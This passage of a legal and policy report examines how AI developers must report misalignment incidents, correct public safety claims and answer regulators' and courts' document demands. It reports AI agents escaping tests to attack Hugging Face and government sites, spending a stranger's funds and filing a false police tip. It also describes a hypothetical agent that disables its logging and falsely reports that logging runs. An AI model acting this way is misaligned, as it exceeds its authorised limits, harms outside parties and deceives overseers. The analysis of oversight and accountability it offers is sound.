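On 16 September OpenAI published criteria for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions or instructions, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams assess it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12, but has no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

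Those priorities serve researchers well, and the last would cover many findings that conflict with a public claim. But none requires staff to check a case against what the company has told the public. OpenAI also warned that the reports aren't a full account of known cases and don't show how often misalignment happens, so readers can't use them to revise a figure such as 99%.

By mid-October the series had reached 19 cases, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four of them, all from June, were disclosed that week, and OpenAI hadn't known about three of those until August or September. In one, an internal model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader had marked some of the model's responses as correct. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet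 on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

By contrast, an incident from 6 October was public within ten days. The long delays came mostly from OpenAI not noticing the incidents, and a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware would not prevent such delays. The complex cases matter most for a company preparing to sell shares, since they may be the most serious and can stay unpublished indefinitely.

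The August report on the Hugging Face intrusion may itself need correcting. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence said this appeared to go beyond the August report, which mentioned the theft of one user's credential, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face*. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, and it told Hugging Face privately about the new findings. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the July intrusion.

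The August report described past events, so any gap in it existed when OpenAI published it. Any duty to fix that gap would therefore be a duty to correct, which American courts accept more readily than a duty to update, provided that the missing activity was material and its absence made the report misleading.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the story. Rai writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':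 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't name.

OpenAI never deployed the model, just as it never deployed the prototype in the July intrusion, so it did not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53. Lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Under the EU Code, a signatory must provide its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. Any risk summary that California received about internal use would be confidential.

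This gap is arguably justified, since no customer ever used the model and the tests worked as intended. But the results could still affect public claims about other models. If the predecessor scored better on the same two evaluations, OpenAI has scores for a model that people were using, which could support or undermine its claims about that model. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2, came out in November. SB 53 requires a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments of the model being deployed, so even if a released model was developed from a shelved one, its developer could argue that the earlier results don't belong in the report.

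### The free-speech objection

Any law requiring companies to publish corrections would face the objection that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI is making that argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. The National Law Review reports that xAI also argues the law destroys trade secrets and gives consumers information they don't want.

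The outcome depends heavily on which standard the courts apply, and LawAI describes three. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and use the narrowest possible means, and most laws fail. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny. The most lenient standard, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, lets a state require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

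On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He reasoned that the disclosures are probably commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But he reviewed the law more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules, and said that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In late July Swift (2026) described the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, and said a decision was due soon. Legal experts fear a broad ruling could threaten disclosure laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

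Two of that court's 2024 rulings give them some reason to worry. In one, it ruled that California probably couldn't require social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In the other, it objected to a California law that made online businesses assess and report the risks their services pose to children, because the law forced the businesses to give opinions on a contested subject. SB 53's risk summaries look uncomfortably similar to those reports. California could answer that SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments made under frameworks they wrote themselves, though the state chose the topics those frameworks must cover.

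The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supports AB 2013, argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that make accurate information about commercial products public. Other supporters of AB 2013 urged the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard in a July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026).

A duty to correct a public claim should survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a general duty to publish test results. The lawyer in *Zauderer* had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. A developer that publishes a 99% figure is in a similar position, because it chose to make the claim and the state would only be requiring it to add what it left out.

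The comparison is weaker for documents that do more than sell a product. A system card is partly a scientific report, and people disagree sharply about catastrophic risk from AI. A court might therefore treat a forced statement that a model is "unacceptably dangerous" as a controversial opinion. It would have more difficulty treating "30 of 200 attempts succeeded" that way, so a correction rule would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it required the numbers and dates.

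## Reporting to regulators without being asked

A developer that finds that one of its public safety claims is wrong may have no duty to tell the public for months, and often has no duty to tell an authority either. California requires a developer to report to the state unprompted in two situations: after a "critical safety incident", and at regular intervals if it has assessed the catastrophic risk of using its models internally. A failed test rarely counts as a critical safety incident.

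### California's critical safety incidents

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
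- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

The first three events require actual harm. In the second, the harm presumably has to approach the Act's catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Stolen weights therefore don't count as an incident until someone is hurt, and a safeguard that fails in 30 of 200 internal attempts doesn't count either.

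The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face probably falls outside the definition too, since nobody has reported an injury. Only the fourth event in the definition could plausibly apply. The exclusion for tests might not help OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. But OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited weaknesses in the test environment without deceiving anyone.

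SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do, so a theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage. The law can therefore protect an engineer who warns the attorney general about a theft that the company doesn't have to report, provided the engineer reasonably believes that it reveals a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

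A frontier developer of any size must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline provides little early warning because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a reportable incident. Except in the deception category, someone will usually have been harmed before the 24 hours begin.

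The state's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face doesn't have to wait for the developer to report. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will mostly depend on an annual summary that the Office must produce for the Legislature and the Governor starting in 2027. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, so it may contain very little if only two or three companies have reported.

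### Summaries of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are the state's main way to learn about bad results from models that never reach customers, such as GPT-6.1 Astra or the prototype in the July intrusion.

If a developer finds on 5 January that an internal model can evade its monitoring, and its next summary is due on 31 March, the state might not hear about it for 12 weeks. A developer can also choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the Office in writing. But under New York's RAISE Act, a developer needs the agreement of the state's AI office to use another schedule, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

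The Act doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs. The summary requirement covers assessments, so a finding that never enters one can stay inside the company. But the safety framework has to cover risk from internal use, which makes it hard for a company to avoid assessments altogether.

Which officials see the summaries matters as much as what the summaries contain. California's attorney general enforces the ban on misleading statements and would want to compare the summaries with the company's public claims. SB 53 expressly allows the Office to pass incident reports to other parts of government, but it has no similar provision for the summaries. New York's AI office may pass on both incident reports and summaries, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.

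### New York's 72 hours

New York's 72-hour limit, which applies from 1 January 2027, starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. If engineers have those facts on Monday morning but the legal department doesn't reach a formal conclusion until Friday, a careful developer would report by Thursday morning. The "or" leaves room to argue that the clock starts on Friday, but the reasonable-belief test would have little purpose if a company could avoid it by deciding slowly.

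California and New York both let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, once the state has designated the federal one as equivalent or stricter. The standard can be voluntary federal guidance, but a developer that chose this route would violate state law by failing to meet it. Unlike California, New York would also require copies of the federal reports.

### Europe's deadlines

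The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice puts numbers on this for its signatories, which must send a first report within:

- two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
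- ten days, for a death
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The period for reporting an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The European definition is much wider than California's because it has no 50-person threshold. If a teenager died after following a chatbot's medical advice, a signatory would have ten days to report the death after linking it to the chatbot. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report of the same death.

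It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that escapes from tests are outside the Act. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

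The text gives that reading some support, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test on Hugging Face's servers. The dispute is mainly about the unreleased model, one of the two behind the July agent. The exclusion can't easily cover the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using it. Punto Informatico expects the dispute could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

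### Washington's demands in October 2026

In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had acted on real government systems during testing. One model was meant to practise on a copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

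The company probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this, since nobody was hurt. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials coordinating AI policy, responded by demanding that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and added that the process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

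The statement has little legal force, because a task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. Congress can, and so can an agency if a statute gives it the power, but the statement cited no statute. It relied on a memorandum of understanding with the AI companies, apparently the accord that six of them had signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes that accord as voluntary. Eight days after calling disclosure mandatory, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

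The demand could still have indirect effects. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, helps lead the task force. If a company publicly promises to report incidents promptly and then doesn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, is also voluntary but more useful to a compliance team. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The definition doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and Hoefer reports that it sets up channels for sharing both with the government. The visa applications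 and the July intrusion both easily fit the definition of a control incident.

The main gap in the control incident category is misbehavior caused by outside attackers. If someone uses a malicious prompt to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies consider the agent instructed, so the event isn't primarily a control incident. The category therefore excludes jailbreaks, the usual way around a safeguard.

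Federal officials were still working on the reporting standards in mid-November. On 12 November, Trump's AI task force also discussed how to get companies to come forward without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes this as an offer to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report. In Congress, Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

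### Older duties that start with knowledge

For about 50 years, companies in other industries have had to report risks before any harm occurs. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They don't have to report information they know the agency already has. EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days in most cases. A company can't wait for conclusive proof, and a single animal study can be enough to require a report.

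Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a consumer product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission allows 24 hours to report, plus up to ten working days to investigate if the company is unsure whether it must. The Commission also presumes that the information reaches the chief executive within five working days of reaching an employee who could be expected to understand it, so passing it up slowly does little to delay the deadline.

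The rules for medicines mix the two approaches. Once a drug is on the market, the manufacturer has 15 days to report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. A company running a clinical trial must also report laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people within 15 days. It has seven days to report unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused.

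Much like those laboratory findings, a developer's private tests provide early evidence, often from artificial conditions, about what might happen to real people. The AI laws in force impose no general duty to report such evidence when it appears.

The older laws benefit from decades of agreement about what a toxic dose or a defective product looks like. AI regulators lack this advantage, so a "substantial risk" standard for AI would lead to many arguments about whether a test result meant anything. It would also produce many reports that government staff would have to read.

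### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told the company that PFOA had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA and tested the blood of pregnant employees. The tests showed that the chemical had passed from at least one mother to her baby, and company records showed that two of seven babies born to exposed workers had eye defects.

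DuPont didn't report the blood results to EPA. It also didn't report finding PFOA in tap water near the plant from 1984, or having information by 1991 that the levels exceeded its own safety guideline for local residents.

EPA received the information in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of local people and had obtained the company's internal files. EPA brought its first complaint in July 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the agency.

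EPA called it the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. The penalty came 24 years after the blood tests, and the whole $16.5 million equalled about three days of DuPont's 2005 profit.

A panel of scientists, set up under a settlement of a residents' lawsuit, later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but no probable link to birth defects. The 1981 alarm may therefore have been partly wrong, but the company had a duty to report the evidence either way. If EPA had seen the blood results in 1981, it could have asked for more studies, and the cancer risk might have come to light much sooner.

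The case also shows that a reporting duty can work badly when only the company knows what is in its files. In 1991 EPA offered capped penalties to chemical companies that searched their own archives for unreported evidence. The companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports, but the 1981 blood results were not among them.

### Four findings, and who must hear about them

Take a large frontier developer that has signed the EU Code, in December 2026. Within one month its staff make four discoveries.

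1. A better test shows that a released model gives far more help with biological weapons than its system card states.
2. During ordinary coding work inside the company, an agent switches off the software that logs its actions and then reports that logging is running.
3. An internal team gets past a released model's biological-weapons safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts. Nobody outside seems to know the method.
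4. An outsider steals a copy of the model's weights. No misuse has come to light.

The last column shows what would happen if a rule like section 8(e) covered AI models.

| Finding | SB 53 | EU Code | Federal practices (voluntary) | A rule like section 8(e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse capability score | No incident report | No incident report, but an updated Model Report to the AI Office | Not a control incident | Probably reportable |
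| Agent disables its monitor | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no incident report, but an updated Model Report if the finding undermines the old one | Control incident; notify the government | Probably reportable |
| Safeguard failure, no harm | No incident report | No incident report, but an updated Model Report | Not a control incident | Probably reportable |
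| Stolen weights | No incident report unless death or injury follows | Report to the AI Office within five days | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident | Reportable |

From January, New York's rules will give the same results as California's, except that the developer will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report the disabled monitor. If the developer uses the model internally, its next internal-use summary under California's law could also include any of the first three findings that it considered in assessing that use.

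The disabled monitor is the hardest case to judge. The false report about logging looks like a deceptive technique, and nobody designed the coding task to elicit it. But the developer might conclude that the agent acted only to finish faster and that the episode shows no greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement alone, about its own product, and if it finds no greater risk, the state never learns that the question came up.

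Two other federal rules may matter for the stolen weights. A listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. A second rule, for critical infrastructure, would require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date and lists information technology among the covered sectors. Whether an AI developer falls within that sector will depend on the final text.

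A March 2025 proposal would have covered most of these findings. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier model before releasing it. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The 30 successful attacks would be reportable because they weaken the claim that the safeguards work, whether or not anyone was harmed. However, a developer could reduce its reporting by claiming less, so somebody would have to check that the case made the necessary claims.

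### What regulators receive

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to European officials. The Indian Express published the officials' remarks just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall view, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which took place in Europe.

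Virkkunen's explanation fits the American cases. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to notice, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A 15-day or 72-hour limit that starts on discovery wouldn't have shortened that delay. The article reports that four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October. Its author, who co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest, estimates that the true number is over 80.

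California hasn't yet published a count of the reports it has received. A low figure in its first annual summary would be hard to interpret, because most of the incidents that got heavy news coverage in 2026 hurt nobody and so probably didn't have to be reported there.

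## Handing over documents in investigations and lawsuits

A company's reports can't include incidents it hasn't noticed, and they may leave out findings it has decided it doesn't have to report. An official who suspects such a gap can demand the underlying records, and so can a private opponent who has sued. Neither has to prove first that a public safety claim was false.

A demand for documents needs legal force to compel a company to comply. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the fifteen states' August letter as a demand for transparency and accountability, but OpenAI could have declined to answer it without breaking any order. Alabama signed the letter and 17 days later issued a subpoena, which a court can enforce.

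### Four kinds of demand

| Demand | Who can use it | Main limits | How a company contests it | Refusal or a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State subpoena | A state attorney general, usually under consumer-protection law | The suspected breach must fall under that law, and the request must be relevant and not too burdensome | Negotiates, then asks a court to cancel or narrow it | A court can order compliance and punish disobedience as contempt; a knowingly false sworn answer is perjury |
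| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC, once its commissioners have authorised an investigation | The subject must be within the FTC's authority, and the demand must be reasonably definite and relevant | Petitions the commissioners, then argues in federal court | A federal court can order compliance; a knowingly false answer can be a crime |
| EU request for information | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The information must bear on compliance with the AI Act | Objects to the Commission; can challenge a fine in the EU's courts | The Commission can impose a fine itself |
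| Discovery | Any party to a lawsuit, including a state that has sued | Requests must be relevant to the claims and proportionate to the case | Objects, and asks the judge for protection | The judge can treat disputed facts as proved, exclude evidence, or decide the case against the company |

In the United States, state attorneys general and the FTC generally cannot punish a company directly for ignoring a demand for documents. They have to ask a judge to enforce it. Lawyers therefore tend to treat the deadline on a subpoena as the start of a negotiation over whose files to search, which search terms to use and what to deliver first.

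Judges rarely side with a company that refuses outright to hand over documents. The Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. The agency's motive can matter, though. In 2023 the Texas attorney general demanded records from Media Matters, a press watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand because it was probably retaliation for the reporting. An AI developer would struggle to argue retaliation if the investigation concerned a break-in that the developer had announced itself.

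A company that wants to challenge an FTC demand must first discuss it with the agency's staff and then petition the commissioners, normally within 20 days. The FTC publishes these petitions, minus any confidential parts, so a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet has a good reason to settle the demand's scope in private.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from an AI provider without a judge's approval. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines, as Mondaq explains. It can fine a provider for ignoring the request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. A business that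 builds on someone else's model can also prompt a request by filing a complaint. In competition cases, EU courts have let companies refuse to answer questions that would amount to confessing a breach, but have not let them withhold existing documents. The courts would probably apply the same rule to requests under the AI Act.

### Discovery and the need for a viable lawsuit

Discovery in a lawsuit exposes more of a company's internal information than most investigations do. An opponent can request documents, send written questions, ask the company to admit facts, and question its staff under oath. A tester who got past a safeguard in 30 of 200 attempts could have to testify about who learned of this and when.

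Private plaintiffs have to file a lawsuit before they can demand a company's documents, and the lawsuit usually has to survive an early motion to dismiss. Federal judges can postpone discovery while they consider the motion, and Congress made the postponement automatic in securities fraud cases in 1995. Investors who think a listed developer hid a bad test result must therefore set out specific facts suggesting that the company knew about the result, without access to the files that would show this.

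Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on news reports for its account of escaped agents. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed it in a California court in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count the staff time it spends countering an unfair practice. If the nonprofits can't show even that, the case may end before they get far into the companies' records.

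State attorneys general don't face that hurdle in their own courts. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Florida can ask for those warnings and any replies in discovery.

### Alabama's subpoena, request by request

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August 2026 under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The state is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke consumer-protection law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI had 25 days to respond, until 14 September. A party to a federal lawsuit normally gets 30 days to respond to a document request, and few such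 requests are this broad.

| Requests | What OpenAI must provide |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 | The name of everyone involved in the July intrusion or the tests that led to it, and a list of every system, account and credential involved |
| 2 and 4 | All documents about the intrusion and those tests, and all materials on how OpenAI found out |
| 5, 6 and 14 | A detailed description of the safety measures during the tests, the documents behind it, and all policies on safe evaluation, including concerns that policies were lacking |
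| 7 | All materials about the unreleased model |
| 8 and 9 | The name of everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and the related documents |
| 10 | Enough documents to show the harm that anyone suffered |
| 11, 12 and 15 | All documents about other cases in which OpenAI's models used credentials or entered systems without permission |
| 13 | All materials about notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and what OpenAI did about them |
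| 16 | All materials about tests that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks |

Several of these requests require OpenAI to write new material as well as search its files. It has to describe its safety measures, list people and systems, and, if it doesn't know an answer, name someone who does. A company that never wrote down how it supervised a test may therefore have to write that account for the state months later. Request 10 is much less demanding because it requires only documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm, so a few good summaries might satisfy it.

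The demand for every draft and version greatly increases the number of documents. If a team edits a system card for three weeks and its software saves five versions a day, OpenAI would have to hand over 105 versions of that one card, plus every marked-up copy. The state would also learn when each sentence changed, so if "85% against skilled attackers" became "99% of attacks" overnight, an investigator would know which day to ask about.

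In the technical appendix, the Alabama Attorney General also asks for each file's author, last editor and location, and the dates it was created, changed and last opened. The last-opened date could show that a manager opened a report of bad test results the day before approving a public claim, but it is weak evidence alone because backup software and file copying can change it. OpenAI must also supply any keys and instructions the state needs to use the databases it hands over. This could matter a great deal for evaluation results, which may be unreadable outside the company's own tools.

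OpenAI must describe any relevant document it no longer has, giving its author, recipients, date, title and contents, and explain how it was destroyed. This instruction also covers lawful deletion, so if a routine setting erased agent traces from May, OpenAI would still have to account for them. It could hardly describe thousands of deleted traces one by one, so it would probably offer to describe the whole category and the deletion schedule.

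The instruction on continuing production may turn out to be the most useful to the state. OpenAI should add new documents as they become available, and the subpoena sets no end date. Requests 11 and 12 cover any other intrusion by an OpenAI model. That would include the theft from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, which OpenAI discovered after the subpoena arrived, and many later discoveries. Alabama has in effect asked for ongoing incident reports, even when nobody was hurt, which is much more than California's SB 53 requires.

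Requests 8 and 9 ask OpenAI to "identify" people, which under the subpoena means giving contact details such as a home or business address, telephone number and email. The state can use these details because people who objected to a test make good witnesses. But an employee who raised a concern in confidence may not want the state to have their home address. OpenAI could offer job titles first, and names only for those who agree or whose evidence turns out to matter.

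Whoever compiles the answer must swear in an affidavit that the search was diligent and complete, that OpenAI withheld nothing except privileged material, and that nobody concealed or altered any document. The signer must also list everyone who helped prepare the answer. The signer, as well as the company, may then have to answer for a missing test record.

OpenAI has plausible objections. Alabama's law concerns trade practices, and the intrusion happened in a test that sold nothing to anyone in Alabama. The state can answer that customers relied on safety promises that covered testing. OpenAI has a stronger objection to the demand for "all" materials about all cyberattack tests, which could bring in years of records with no connection to July. Security is also a concern because, read literally, request 7 covers the unreleased model itself, and request 16 would put working attack methods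 on the portable drives the appendix calls for. A sensible compromise would let state investigators inspect that material on OpenAI's premises.

### Federal and European demands

In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, two weeks after saying it was investigating them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC plans to subpoena outside organisations later. If those organisations include testing firms or victims such as Hugging Face, the FTC can compare their records with what the two developers hand over.

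CBS News also wrote that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, which looks like a mistake. The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to compel testimony to its own investigators, and Congress can issue its own subpoenas.

Myrow (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such FTC investigations can take years. The agency had sent OpenAI an earlier demand in 2023 about false statements ChatGPT made about people, and more than two years later it had announced no case.

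The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The other set was about safety. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said it went to the largest companies and asked what measures they had, how they had used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. By early November they had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO.

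On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic narrower follow-up questions about the number of incidents and the models involved. A company can answer a question about its procedures by sending its policies, but giving a count is riskier because a later discovery can prove it wrong and other authorities are asking for the same figure. OpenAI has given California a number, and if it gives Brussels a different one, it will need to explain how the definitions differ. Virkkunen said that a formal investigation could follow.

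### California's lawsuit

California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September with further questions about cybersecurity incidents, the state's Attorney General announced the next day. A lawsuit against OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation followed on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's central claim in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) is that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its tests. The state alleges that OpenAI gave assurances that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the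 attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cites the complaint. The article reports the state's claim that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face in July. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days, two days less than in Hugging Face's timeline.

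Other alleged targets include software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Agents also allegedly attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, since "loss of control" could cover anything from a break-in to an agent that opened a forbidden web page. OpenAI had also warned that its published cases weren't a full account, so the difference doesn't by itself make those reports false, but it does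 show how much the public record can leave out.

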